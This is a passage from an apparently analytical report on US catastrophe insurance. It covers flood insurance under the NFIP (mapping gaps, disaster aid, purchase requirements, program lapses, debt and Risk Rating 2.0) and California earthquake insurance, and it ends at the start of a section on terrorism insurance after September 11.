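Such errors are common. The maps generally leave out flooding from heavy rain, the cause of the Kentucky disaster. Some rural maps date from the 1980s, and a revision usually takes three to five years and sometimes more than six. New buildings can also change where water goes after a map is finished, according to GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021). In 2026, GAO used First Street's data to estimate that about 13 million high-risk properties were outside the mapped areas.

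Surveys of owners' beliefs are harder to interpret. Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* reports that 64% of homeowners surveyed in 2023 by the reinsurer Munich Re and an industry institute said their homes were not at risk. Most of them were probably right or nearly right. GAO lists a more telling mistake, the belief that ordinary home insurance pays for floods. People who believe this think they are already covered, so they have not decided to go without flood insurance.

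### Does expected aid keep people from insuring?

Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) measured charity hazard among flood victims in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* They combined flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011 with records of the two main kinds of federal aid, FEMA grants to households and low-interest Small Business Administration loans. A simple comparison would mislead because a bad flood brings more aid and also frightens people into buying insurance. They therefore also used instrumental variables, a method that isolates differences in aid unrelated to the flood's severity.

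Grants reduced the demand for insurance. An early version of the study, described in R Street's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance*, estimated that each additional $1,000 in the average grant reduced cover by up to $6,000. Loans had no systematic effect, according to a Wharton brief by the same team (2015), as one would expect because borrowers have to repay them.

A $6,000 reduction in cover for $1,000 of aid is less than 3% of the average policy's cover at the end of 2010, which was about $218,000. A county-level study, *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US*, found the opposite, with the number of policies rising 5.2% in the year after federal payouts. Part of that increase may be the usual jump after a flood, and part may come from a rule, described by the Congressional Research Service, that people in mapped areas who accept certain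 FEMA grants must buy flood insurance and keep it.

Disaster aid is too small to justify going uninsured. Bradt and colleagues put the average grant at a few thousand dollars. Households that applied for federal disaster loans between 2005 and 2013 had average damage of more than $80,000, over a year's income, and the average loan was $42,000. These households probably had more damage than most, but a $4,000 grant would have covered only about one-twentieth of their average loss.

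Such grants should matter little. The household facing a 1 in 200 chance of losing $200,000 would pay up to $1,384 for full cover without aid, and about $1,335 if it could count on a $5,000 grant. Even if it could count on $34,000, once the most that FEMA would give one household, it would pay up to about $1,071, which is more than its expected loss of $1,000.

Charity hazard could still be strong if people expect much more generous aid than they would get, and GAO lists this among consumers' misperceptions. The old survey by Kunreuther and Slovic, in which many uninsured owners expected no federal help, counts against it as a general explanation. Overestimating aid is also becoming riskier. Rabb (2026), in *Flood Insurance Gap Will Squeeze Local Governments and Homeowners, Moody's Says*, reports that Moody's analysts expect cuts in federal aid to leave more of the losses with households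 and local governments.

### Why the purchase requirement leaks

A purchase requirement doesn't depend on owners' beliefs, so it should work whatever their reason for refusing insurance. GAO calls it the main reason people buy flood insurance and estimates that 43% of properties inside the mapped areas are covered, compared with 2% outside. Some of that difference would exist without the law, because owners inside the mapped areas face more risk and have a map showing it. Gallagher, using earlier GAO data, calculated that 97% of policyholders had bought by choice.

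Data from New York City help to settle the question, because they separate owners with mortgages from owners without. The Congressional Research Service summarises a 2017 study of the city with these take-up rates:

| Property | With a mortgage | Without a mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the mapped area | 61% in 2012, 73% in 2016 | 37% |
| Outside the mapped area | 37% | 32% |

Inside the mapped area, owners with mortgages were 24 to 36 percentage points more likely to have flood insurance than owners without them. Outside it, where the requirement doesn't apply, the gap was 5 points. Owners inside the area without mortgages, who had the same map and similar risk but no legal duty to insure, bought insurance about as often as people outside. The requirement therefore seems to have a large effect in New York, though take-up outside the mapped area was so far above the national 2% that the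 city may not be typical.

Most owners subject to the requirement have flood insurance, but a sizeable minority don't. Compliance varies by region. A 2006 study estimated it at 43% in the Midwest and 88% in the West. Federal regulators publish no official statistics on compliance.

The largest gap in the purchase requirement is that it applies only inside the mapped flood zone. If 43% of high-risk properties inside the zone have cover and 2% of those outside do, an overall rate of 14% implies that about 70% of high-risk properties lie outside. Perfect enforcement inside the zone would still leave about two-thirds of all high-risk properties uninsured. GAO has asked Congress to make FEMA consider every source of flooding, including heavy rain, when it decides who must buy insurance.

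Lenders also do not always enforce the purchase requirement. After a 1998 flood in northern Vermont, FEMA found that 84% of homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, although the law required 45% of those uninsured owners to have it. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues point out that a bank asks for proof of insurance when it makes the loan but may not check that the owner renews. It may also sell the mortgage to a bank in a dry part of the country that knows little about floods or the requirement. Lenders have a stake in the houses, but a 2021 GAO review found violations in 2% to 23% of regulators' examinations, and 42% of the violations involved a lack of cover.

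The study of how long people keep their policies found that owners inside the mapped areas dropped them as quickly as owners outside, even though many of those inside were required to keep them. Weak checking would explain this. A later analysis, Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance*, found that policies in the 100-year floodplain do last longer, so enforcement may have improved. Since January 2016 most regulated lenders have had to collect the premium with the mortgage payment, which makes it harder for an owner to let the policy lapse unnoticed. Nobody has published data on how much this helped. New York's rise from 61% to 73% covers the same years, but it also followed Hurricane Sandy, which flooded the city in 2012.

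The purchase requirement doesn't apply to many owners, because they have no mortgage or have one that the law doesn't cover. The law doesn't cover loans from family, or loans that a private mortgage company makes and keeps on its own books. One study estimated that the requirement applied to at least 77% of mortgages in the mapped areas in 2003. The requirement ends when the owner pays off the loan, so older owners without a mortgage can go without flood insurance, even though most of their wealth may be in their homes.

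An owner who meets the purchase requirement can still be underinsured. The $250,000 limit doesn't rise with the cost of rebuilding, and it is less than half the value of a $600,000 house. GAO has recommended that Congress raise coverage limits.

### When the program itself lapses

The requirement also depends on insurance being available. Congress authorises the program for a limited time and has passed 36 short-term extensions since September 2017, according to *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (Hemenway, 2026). If the authorisation lapses, FEMA can't sell or renew policies. It keeps paying claims from the money it has, but it can borrow only $1 billion from the Treasury, compared with the usual limit of more than $30 billion.

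A month-long lapse in the federal flood program in June 2010 cancelled or delayed an estimated 1,400 home sales a day, because buyers in mapped flood zones could not get the insurance their lenders required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025). The largest private company selling the program's policies left the program in 2011, reportedly because of the paperwork from lapses and short extensions. During the 43-day lapse in October and November 2025, some lenders stopped requiring flood insurance.

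The program lapsed again at the end of January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Opportunity for Private Flood Insurers With Threat of Another NFIP Lapse* (2026). Congress renewed it in February and again in September. The September extension runs only through 11 December 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

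## Flood insurance in the United States: prices below cost and their effect on risk

FEMA has long sold many flood policies for less than they cost to provide. These low prices have left the National Flood Insurance Program with a debt it cannot realistically repay, and critics argue that the prices also encourage people to build and stay where floods are likely.

### How premiums came to be too low

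Congress wants FEMA to keep flood insurance affordable and the program solvent, and for most of the program's history affordability came first. Owners of buildings older than their area's first flood map paid a discounted premium. Some newer buildings had "grandfathered" prices, which let owners keep paying the old zone's price after a revised map put their building in a riskier zone.

Even the supposedly full price was crude. It depended mostly on a building's flood zone and its height relative to the flood with a 1% yearly chance, and FEMA charged the same rates nationwide. The price did not account for flooding from heavy rain or for the value of the house, so $250,000 of cover cost the same on a $250,000 house as on a $5 million one. Damage to just 5% of the expensive house would cause a $250,000 claim, while the cheaper house would have to be destroyed. As a result, owners of modest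 homes tended to pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little.

FEMA therefore did not know how large its subsidy was. In September 2021, it believed that 22% of policies cost less than the full price. After FEMA priced properties individually, GAO found that the share was 66%.

### The program's debt

Until 2005 the program borrowed modest sums from the Treasury and paid them back. Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026) gives the debt for each fiscal year:

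| Fiscal year | Main events | Debt at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Several years of borrowing to pay claims | $0.9 billion |
| 2003 | The program repays the last of its debt | $0 |
| 2006 | Claims from Hurricane Katrina and other storms of 2005 | $16.9 billion |
| 2013 | Claims from Hurricane Sandy | $24.0 billion |
| 2017 | Earlier floods, then Hurricane Harvey | $30.4 billion |
| 2018 | Congress cancels $16 billion; FEMA borrows $6.1 billion for Harvey, Irma and Maria | $20.5 billion |
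| 2025 | FEMA borrows another $2 billion | $22.5 billion |

In September 2017 the program reached its borrowing limit while it still owed money to victims of Hurricane Harvey. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel some of the debt so that FEMA could borrow again. Congress cancelled $16 billion in October, and two weeks later FEMA borrowed $6.1 billion. The program had also bought private reinsurance on a large scale for the first time that year, and claims from Harvey used up all $1.04 billion of the coverage.

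Interest on the program's debt now costs about $619 million a year, or nearly $140 per policy. Current policyholders are therefore paying for floods that happened before many of them joined. GAO calculated in 2023 that repaying the debt over 30 years, while keeping the discounts, would require a 60% surcharge on every policy. Many owners would probably drop their coverage in response, leaving fewer people to repay the debt.

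GAO attributes most of the debt to the discounts. The program seemed financially sound for decades because it could pay ordinary claims, but an insurer of catastrophes also needs to build up a surplus in years with few disasters. GAO put the shortfall in premiums at $2.7 billion for 2023. A little over six years of shortfalls that size would equal everything the program borrowed after the storms of 2005, though earlier shortfalls may well have been smaller, and FEMA had no reliable way to measure them. Even with accurate prices, the program might have had to borrow, because a disaster can strike before an insurer has saved enough.

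### The laws of 2012 and 2014

Congress tried to end the discounts with the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012. Premiums for second homes, businesses and severely flood-prone houses would rise by 25% a year until they reached the full price. The law also required FEMA to phase out grandfathered prices, and it ended the discount on an older house when its owner sold it.

That last change could lower home values at once, because buyers who expect to pay more for insurance every year will offer less for a house. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent extra cost of $1,000 a year is equivalent to paying $20,000 today, so owners could lose that much of their home's value even if their own premiums had not yet changed.

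Homeowners and politicians from flood-prone areas protested, and Congress reversed much of the law with the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act of 2014. The act restored grandfathered prices and again let buyers take over a seller's discount. It limited price increases to 18% a year for most policies but kept the 25% increases for properties such as second homes and businesses.

The 2014 law also added a yearly surcharge of $25 for main homes and $250 for other properties to help pay for the discounts. Policyholders who already pay the full price owe it too, so they subsidise the others.

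### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA's new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, replaced the zone-based rates. FEMA estimates the average yearly losses for groups of similar houses using several computer models of floods, which include heavy rain, and checks the estimates against the program's claims from 1992 to 2018. It then adds expenses, the cost of reinsurance and a charge for unusually bad years to calculate the total that premiums should raise. It divides that total among policyholders according to features such as a house's distance from water, elevation, foundation and rebuilding cost.

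The new prices were due in October 2020, a month before a presidential election, but President Trump delayed them by a year. New customers have paid the full price since October 2021. Existing customers began moving towards it in 2022, under Congress's caps on yearly increases.

GAO gives the example of a homeowner who had been paying $1,017 but should pay $2,200. The cap limits the first increased premium to $1,200, which leaves the owner with a $1,000 discount. Reaching $2,200 would take five yearly increases if the full price did not rise in the meantime.

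About 19% of policies became cheaper immediately. But at the end of 2022 the median policy cost $689 a year, compared with a full price of $1,288, and 9% of policies needed increases of 300% or more to reach full price. GAO estimated that 95% of policies would reach it by 2037, with a total shortfall of $26.7 billion by then. Some members of Congress have proposed a 9% cap on annual increases, which would lengthen the transition to 34 years and raise the shortfall to $69 billion.

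Louisiana and nine other Republican-led states sued in 2023 to overturn the new prices, arguing that the prices conflict with the program's aim of offering insurance at reasonable rates. Louisiana has about 400,000 of the program's policies, many of them in low- and middle-income areas along the coast. Frank (2026) reports in *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* that the Justice Department asked a judge in July to dismiss the case, with much the same arguments as the Biden administration. A council that Trump created to review FEMA had endorsed the new prices in May.

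Neptune Flood's *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* (2026) updates GAO's figures with FEMA's records. By June 2026, about 56% of policies were at full price, up from a third at the end of 2022. The remaining discounts were worth $2.6 billion a year. Neptune is a private flood insurer and would benefit if the federal program stopped selling new policies, as it recommends, but its figures fit the path that GAO projected. The largest discounts will last longest. Insuring one house in Florida costs $856 a year, and it would take about 15 increases of 18% to reach the full price of $10,200.

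### What accurate prices do to take-up

Higher prices have driven some customers away. The number of federal contracts fell 14.4% between October 2021 and June 2026, from 4.1 million to 3.5 million, according to Neptune. The number of insured homes and other units fell by only 8.7%, because one contract can cover a whole condominium building. *Homeowners drop flood insurance as FEMA rates rise* (Frank, 2025) describes a study that found nearly a quarter of a million households had dropped their cover since the increases began.

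Some of these owners may have bought private policies instead, but Neptune's data cannot show whether they did. GAO reported in October 2026 that growth in private coverage had offset the decline in federal policies since 2010. That decline began before Risk Rating 2.0.

A fair price would drive away many owners who would be better off insured, because they undervalue insurance. Wagner found that only about half of high-risk owners would pay as much as their own expected payout. If owners valued insurance correctly, a fair price would drive away only those who didn't need it.

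The program saves money when a customer with a discounted policy leaves, because the premium did not cover the policy's cost. GAO estimated that if 6% of these customers left each year, the total shortfall would drop from $26.7 billion to $19 billion. Households that left would bear their own flood losses unless they found private cover, and taxpayers would pay part of those losses through disaster aid.

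FEMA's full price may still be lower than a private insurer would need to charge, because the program pays no taxes and does not have to earn a return for investors, as an insurance industry representative told the Senate in 2025. The review council wants to move some policies to private insurers. The program cannot refuse a customer for being too risky, and the Congressional Research Service warns that private insurers may choose the safer properties and leave the program with the most flood-prone ones.

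### Does cheap cover make people careless?

Insurance could increase flood losses by making households take less care to protect their homes, or by encouraging more people to live in dangerous places. Trout distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. A driver's level of care is how cautiously she drives each mile, and her level of activity is how many miles she drives. A homeowner takes care by moving the furnace out of the basement or buying flood barriers, while building a house on a riverbank increases the level of activity.

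*Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (Hudson and colleagues, 2017) compared insured and uninsured households in Germany and the United States and found that the insured took no less care to protect their homes. Insured families still have plenty to lose in a flood, because they must pay a deductible, the federal policy leaves some costs uncovered, and no policy can replace family photographs. Such comparisons can miss some moral hazard, because cautious people may be more likely both to buy insurance and to protect their homes. They also provide little evidence on whether cheap insurance led people to live on a flood plain in the first place.

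### Does it encourage building in dangerous places?

In *The Perverse Effects of Subsidized Weather Insurance* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that subsidised premiums lead too many people to build on exposed coasts and flood plains. Charging each owner for the risk discourages such building by making it expensive to live in a dangerous place, but subsidies hide that cost. Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that the subsidies go largely to wealthier households.

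How much a subsidy encourages building depends on its form. The discount for older buildings cannot have caused their construction, because they were built before the flood maps, but it could have persuaded owners to repair a flooded house instead of moving. Grandfathered prices protected owners near the edge of a zone from higher premiums when the map changed, which made building there less financially risky. The zone-based rates probably did the most to encourage new construction, since someone who built an expensive house on the most flood-prone plot in a zone paid little more for insurance than the owner of a cheap house on the safest plot.

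The size of the discount matters too. The median policy in 2022 cost $599 less than its full price. A permanent discount of that size would be worth about $12,000 at 5% interest, which seems unlikely to persuade many people to live beside a river. The Florida house that costs $856 a year to insure has a discount of $9,344, worth about $187,000 on the same assumptions. A discount that large could plausibly have led people to build or stay in places like that. Owners of new houses now pay the full price from the start, so the federal discount no longer rewards building them.

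The program has not stopped development in flood zones. Claims Journal (2025) calls this one of the program's failures, and Rabb reports that analysts at Moody's expect more such development to add to losses. But building in flood zones might have grown even faster without the program, because communities must regulate construction there to take part. It is impossible to tell from the growth alone whether the low prices or the building rules had the larger effect.

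### Houses that flood again and again

Repeatedly flooded houses seem to be the clearest evidence that insurance keeps people in dangerous places. FEMA generally counts a property as a "repetitive loss" if it has had two claims of at least $1,000 within ten years. Cackley (2026) told Congress in *Flood Risk Mitigation* that such properties make up about 2.5% of the program's policies, while properties with two or more losses have received 48% of all claims by value. The figures cover different groups, because the 48% includes past claims on houses that no longer have a policy or have since been raised or demolished. Even so, a small group of properties clearly accounts for a large share of the cost.

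The number of repetitive loss properties that nobody has made safer rose from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026. Cheap insurance may have contributed, but the number would tend to grow anyway, because a property stays in the count until someone reduces its risk.

Some owners stay because leaving is difficult. State or local governments can use federal money to buy a flood-prone house and demolish it, but the process usually takes at least two or three years. By February 2026, FEMA had approved 82 purchases in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene, which struck in September 2024, and more than 575 applications were still pending.

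Risk Rating 2.0 now charges more for repeated claims. Cackley describes a house in South Carolina that has flooded once since April 2023 and has a premium of $1,507. A second claim would add $482 to the next premium, and a third would bring the surcharge to $964. These increases are small compared with the cost of moving or elevating a house.

### Helping people without lowering the premium

Discounts are a poor way to help people who can't afford insurance. By Neptune's count, houses that would cost more than $1 million to rebuild make up 4% of policies but receive at least 17% of the discounts. Second homes, rentals and businesses receive 42%. The poorest fifth of neighbourhoods receive 16%, less than any other fifth.

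GAO has recommended that Congress charge everyone the full price and help low-income owners through a separate program in the federal budget. Congress could then see the cost each year instead of discovering it after a hurricane. GAO compared two designs for existing policyholders:

- The government pays whatever part of the premium exceeds 1% or 2% of household income, for people below a set income. A household that earns $40,000 would pay $400 of a $900 premium under the 1% rule. The first year would cost between $585 million and $2 billion.
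- The government pays 40%, 60% or 80% of the premium, with more for poorer households. The same household would pay $180 if it earned half the local median income. The first year would cost about $1.3 billion.

GAO estimated that the discounts cost about $3.9 billion in 2023. Targeted help could cost less than GAO estimated, because GAO used each neighbourhood's median income and policyholders tend to earn more than their neighbours. Proposals to help low-income buyers have stalled in Congress, according to ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it* (2026).

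The design of the subsidy also affects whether owners reduce their risk. Suppose the household earning $40,000 could cut its full premium from $3,000 to $2,000 by protecting its house. Under the 1% rule, it would pay $400 either way. If the government paid 80% of the premium, the household would save $200 a year. With a grant fixed at $1,500 whatever the premium, the household would save the full $1,000.

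Even the full saving on premiums may not cover the cost of major work. Raising a house cost an average of $107,000 in federal projects between 2008 and 2014. A 30-year loan for that amount at 3% interest would cost about $5,460 a year, so the work would pay for itself only if it cut the full-price premium by more than that. For most houses, cheaper measures would make more sense. Several studies that GAO cites propose combining a low-interest loan for the work with a means-tested voucher for the insurance.

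## Earthquake insurance in California

Since 1985, any company that sells home insurance in California has had to offer earthquake insurance too. Homeowners are free to refuse it, whereas the federal flood program requires some owners to buy insurance. In 2025, about 85% of homeowners' policies in the state had no earthquake cover alongside them.

### The duty to offer and the Northridge earthquake

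*The California Earthquake Authority* (Marshall 2017), written by the Authority's general counsel, traces the rule to a bargain. Home policies excluded earthquake damage, but lawsuits had cast doubt on the exclusions where a cause the policy did cover had contributed to the damage. In 1984 the state legislature protected the exclusions and, in return, required insurers to offer earthquake cover with each new home policy and again every two years.

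Normally a customer applies for insurance and the company decides whether to accept. Under the California rule, the company must make the offer and the contract is complete when the customer accepts, so the company can't turn down a fragile house on a fault line. It can avoid the earthquake risk only by not selling home insurance. After 2001, Congress similarly required insurers to offer terrorism cover.

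By 1993 about a quarter of insured households had earthquake cover, usually with the same limits as their home policy. Marshall thinks insurers set the price by watching their competitors and gave too little attention to the risk.

On 17 January 1994 a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Northridge, in the San Fernando Valley area of Los Angeles. Over the next seven years insurers paid $15.3 billion in claims, almost four times the $3.95 billion that all California earthquake insurers had collected in premiums from 1969 to 1994, according to Insurance Journal. In its article *Twenty Years Later Big Lesson From Northridge Quake Lost* (2014), an industry representative said such a shortfall proved that the cover had been underpriced.

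The ratio alone doesn't prove that insurers had misjudged the risk, because if a disaster of this size happened once a century on average, a fair price would have raised only about a quarter of its cost in 25 years. The insurers' own loss estimates are better evidence. They first put the loss at about $2.5 billion, and the figure grew for more than two years until it reached $12.5 billion, according to a chapter published by the National Academies.

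Insurers asked the legislature to repeal the duty to offer earthquake cover, but it refused because it feared that the cover would disappear. Insurers then began to leave the home insurance market. By January 1995, companies with 93% of that market had restricted or stopped selling new home policies, according to the California Earthquake Authority. Mortgage lenders require home insurance, so the shortage threatened house sales across the state.

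In 1995 the legislature let insurers meet their duty to offer earthquake coverage with a "mini-policy" that covered much less. It had a deductible of 15% of the house's insured value and paid at most $5,000 for belongings and $1,500 for the cost of living elsewhere. Insurers still avoided the market, and the shortage was at its worst in the summer of 1996. The legislature eventually let them transfer the earthquake risk to someone else.

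### How the California Earthquake Authority works

The California Earthquake Authority opened in December 1996. Home insurers that join it sell its policies and handle the claims, but the Authority bears the losses. Before it could open, insurers with 70% of the home market had to commit to joining and to contributing a total of at least $700 million. The Authority also needed reinsurance worth twice that sum and a ruling that it owed no federal income tax.

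Home insurance sales returned to normal within about a year (Insurance Journal, *The California Earthquake Authority 20 Years Later*, 2016), but earthquake insurance did not recover. The California Earthquake Authority sold only the mini-policy at first, and its prices were considerably higher than before because the law requires it to charge enough to cover its costs. The share of homeowners with earthquake cover fell from 33% in 1996 to 21% in 1997 (Pothon, Gueguen and colleagues, *California earthquake insurance unpopularity*, 2019).

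The governor, the state treasurer and the elected insurance commissioner are the voting members of the Authority's board, but the state is not liable for the Authority's claims. Neither is the fund that pays the customers of failed private insurers. The Authority pays claims from premiums, investment income, borrowing, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds. After a very large earthquake, the companies that joined can also be required to contribute more money, up to a limit.

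At the end of 2025, the California Earthquake Authority (CEA) could pay up to $19.7 billion in claims, according to Gallin's *CEA’s total reinsurance limit rose to $7.912bn at year-end 2025* (2026). Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds supplied 40% of that. The board aims to be able to cover losses so large that they should occur in only one year in 350 to 500. The Authority has said that it could pay every claim if the 1906 San Francisco earthquake happened again. The rating agency AM Best has nevertheless cut the Authority's financial strength rating from A- to B++, citing a reduced capacity to pay claims, according to Insurance Insider US's *AM Best downgrades CEA ratings citing reduced claims-paying capacity*.

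If the Authority runs out of money, it can't go bankrupt, but it may pay each customer the same fraction of what they are owed, or pay in instalments. Its policies covered $656.3 billion of property in April 2026, according to Artemis. If claims came to 6% of that, or about $39 billion, customers would receive roughly half of what their policies promised. At the board's target, the chance of a shortfall at some point in 30 years is about 6% to 8%, so the cover is worth slightly less to a buyer than its face value.

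The Authority had 968,479 policies in 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*. Other insurers had 623,169, up from about 271,000 in 2015, and accounted for most of the market's growth over that decade. The Authority and these insurers together covered 12.5% of all households with home insurance, including renters, and 15.2% of those with a homeowner's policy. Coverage was higher than in 2015 but well below its level before Northridge.

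### What a buyer gets for the premium

The average homeowner's earthquake policy cost $1,440 in 2025 and insured about $890,000 of property, or $1.62 for each $1,000 of coverage. At that rate, insurance on a $600,000 house would cost $972 a year.

Much earthquake damage falls within the deductible. The Authority began to offer a choice of deductibles from 5% to 25% in 2016, with higher premiums for the smaller ones. For the $600,000 house, the policy would pay these amounts towards repairs:

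| Damage to the house | 5% deductible | 15% deductible | 25% deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $150,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| $600,000 (destroyed) | $570,000 | $510,000 | $450,000 |

A policy with a 15% deductible therefore protects an owner against ruin, but she should expect to pay for cracked walls and a fallen chimney herself. Suppose the house has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being destroyed. The policy's expected payout is then $510 a year, and the $972 premium is 1.9 times that. Counting partial damage would raise the expected payout somewhat. The high cost of capital for rare losses accounts for part of the gap between premium and payout.

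Two careful people with the same house could reasonably make opposite choices about this policy if one is more averse to risk. An owner with $1 million in total wealth and the logarithmic utility described earlier would pay up to about $820 for it, and so should decline. An owner twice as averse to risk would pay up to about $1,400 and should buy.

The odds are uncertain. Pothon and colleagues mapped every Californian earthquake since 1952 that shook an area hard enough to cause heavy damage and counted the people living there. They estimate that a homeowner's yearly chance of being in such an area is 0.038%, or about 1 in 2,600. At those odds, the expected yearly payout would be less than $200 even if every house in the area were destroyed. But more than four-fifths of the people they counted were in a single earthquake, Northridge, and the period included nothing like the 1906 earthquake,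 so their figure could easily be several times too low.

Prices also vary with location. Marshall reports that the same house cost four times as much to insure in San Francisco as in Sacramento. A modest policy on a two-storey house in Concord, near San Francisco, would cost more than $3,100 a year, according to CBS News' *In Heart of Earthquake Country, Most Homeowners Go Without Quake Insurance*.

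Owners can lower their premiums by strengthening their houses. In 2016 the Authority introduced discounts of up to 20% for bolting and bracing older houses, with the largest discounts for houses built before 1940. An owner paying $3,100 a year would save up to $620, which is much more noticeable than the $155 saved under the earlier 5% discount.

### Price against perceived risk

Howard Kunreuther's survey of homeowners, published in 1978, included the 1,006 Californians mentioned earlier. As Pothon and colleagues summarise it, uninsured owners tended to overestimate the damage an earthquake would do to them and did not know how they would recover, but they thought an earthquake was too rare to worry about. Owners' decisions to insure had little to do with their income. Kunreuther's team could not predict each owner's choice from the price of insurance and the owner's own estimate of the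 risk, partly because many owners could not put a number on the risk.

Price comes up more often in recent explanations. In the 2014 poll, some Californians said the insurance cost too much, while others had forgotten Northridge or expected the government to help them. Marshall adds that some owners wrongly believe their home policy covers earthquakes.

Pothon and colleagues tried to measure the two influences separately. They assumed that owners maximise expected utility, and that owners expect to lose the whole house in an earthquake if uninsured and to be fully covered if insured. They then found the perceived risk and degree of risk aversion that best reproduced take-up between 1997 and 2016. The perceived yearly risk was 0.027%, about 70% of their estimate of the true risk.

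According to the model, correcting that misperception for every owner would raise take-up only from 14% to 21%. The average premium would have to fall from $980 to $310 for half of owners to insure, and to $160 for all of them to insure. The team concluded that price is the main obstacle, but acknowledged that insurers could not cover their claims by charging $160 a policy.

This probably overstates the effect of price. The team assumed that perceived risk stayed constant from 1997 to 2016, so the model attributes the whole decline in take-up to rising premiums, even though memories of Northridge were also fading. It implies that a 10% rise in premiums cuts take-up by about 10%. Bradt's estimates for flood insurance were between 2% and 3% for the same rise, though some price reforms had larger effects. The model's apparent near-perfect fit to the longer record is also weak evidence for the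 effect of price, since one of the points it fits is 1992, when take-up was 100% because California had made a small amount of cover compulsory.

Purchases after earthquakes suggest that perceived risk matters too. Pothon and colleagues cite several studies that found that more people bought insurance in the year after a destructive earthquake. Their estimates of perceived risk, which go back to the 1920s, rise by 65% around the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 and by 49% around Northridge. They inferred these increases from the total premiums Californians paid, assuming that a price rise drives away enough customers to leave the total almost unchanged. Average premiums jumped after Northridge, so if customers are less sensitive to price than the model assumes, part of the 49% increase reflects higher prices rather than higher perceived risk.

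Earthquakes don't always lead people to buy insurance. The team found no rise in purchases after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, which badly damaged parts of the San Francisco Bay Area. Many policyholders there learned that much of their loss fell within the deductible, and some cancelled. Small earthquakes may even reassure people. CBS News quotes an observer who thinks each harmless tremor strengthens the belief that there is no need to worry.

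Owners seem to know something about their own earthquake risk. *Risk awareness and adverse selection in catastrophe insurance* found that, within each area where the Authority charges a uniform base rate, owners at greater risk were more likely to buy coverage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people treat the risk as zero.

Perceived risk probably determines whether an owner considers earthquake insurance, and price probably determines whether an owner who considers it buys it. Lower premiums would not persuade people who throw the offer away unread, and a vivid reminder of the Northridge earthquake would not help owners in Concord who cannot afford $3,100 a year.

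Many owners with mortgages may already be paying for earthquake risk without being insured against it. Most banks don't require home buyers to have earthquake insurance. A 2016 analysis cited by Pothon and colleagues found that banks instead kept the risk and charged about 0.2 percentage points more interest. The extra interest costs roughly as much as the average earthquake premium, but it protects the bank rather than the owner.

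### A duty to buy

After an earthquake in 1999 exposed how few homes were insured, Turkey set up the Turkish Catastrophe Insurance Pool in 2000 to provide earthquake cover that homeowners must buy. The state doesn't pursue people who fail to insure, according to Statista (2024), but homes without a policy cannot get electricity, water or gas. Because this check happens when people open an account, it probably does less about those who let the policy lapse later. American lenders' checks on flood insurance have the same weakness.

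By the early 2020s, a little over half of Turkish homes had the compulsory earthquake insurance, several times California's share. In February 2023, two earthquakes struck south-eastern Turkey within nine hours and killed tens of thousands of people. The pool paid out about 40 billion lira (Palanci, 2026, *Turkey’s Earthquake Insurance Pool*), or about $2.1 billion at the exchange rate of the time. That was roughly a third of the 116.9 billion lira in total insured property losses reported by Middle East Insurance Review.

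The pool paid for at most about 4% of the damage to housing, which the Turkish government put at more than $50 billion. Many of the ruined homes had no policy, and the policies paid only up to a fixed limit. According to Atlas Magazine, the government spent another 105 billion lira on aid to victims that year, more than two and a half times what the pool paid.

Better enforcement might have exhausted the pool. S&P Global reported that the pool could pay up to 46 billion lira in claims in 2021, mostly from reinsurance. If about half the damaged homes were insured, covering all of them on the same terms would have brought claims to around 80 billion lira.

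In 1992 California made earthquake coverage compulsory for homeowners by adding between $12 and $60 a year to their insurance premiums. The state promised up to $15,000 for earthquake damage, at a price almost anyone could pay. But the fund had no surplus and very little reinsurance, and the insurance commissioner told the legislature that it was insolvent by design. The legislature abolished it after one year. Marshall, who was the fund's lawyer, believes that if it had still existed when the Northridge earthquake struck, the fees for inspecting damaged houses could have used up its money before it paid any claims.

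When insurers must offer cover but customers can refuse it, few people buy it if the price is high, and insurers who dislike the risk may stop selling the main policy that the offer must accompany. Requiring people to buy cover means more of them have it, but it also puts the government under pressure to keep premiums low and promised payments small. Neither requirement provides the capital to pay for a disaster.

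California's politicians have since resisted making earthquake insurance compulsory. In the mid-1990s the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac tried to require it for some California condominiums. The legislature passed a law to slow the plan, which Freddie Mac eventually dropped. The law that created the Authority provides for closing it if Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae imposes such a requirement on Californian homes. A general requirement would also have needed far more capital. If every homeowner's policy in California had included earthquake cover in 2025, insurers would have had to insure more than six times as many homes against earthquakes.

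## Terrorism insurance after September 11, 2001

Evidence from floods and earthquakes is mostly about households, but the main buyers of terrorism insurance in the United States are companies, which get it through their commercial policies. Until 2001 they rarely had to think about it, because insurers included it at no extra charge.

### A risk that insurers had not priced

Before September 11, 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism, either explicitly or because they didn't exclude it, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. The attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, or about $59 billion in 2024 dollars according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office.

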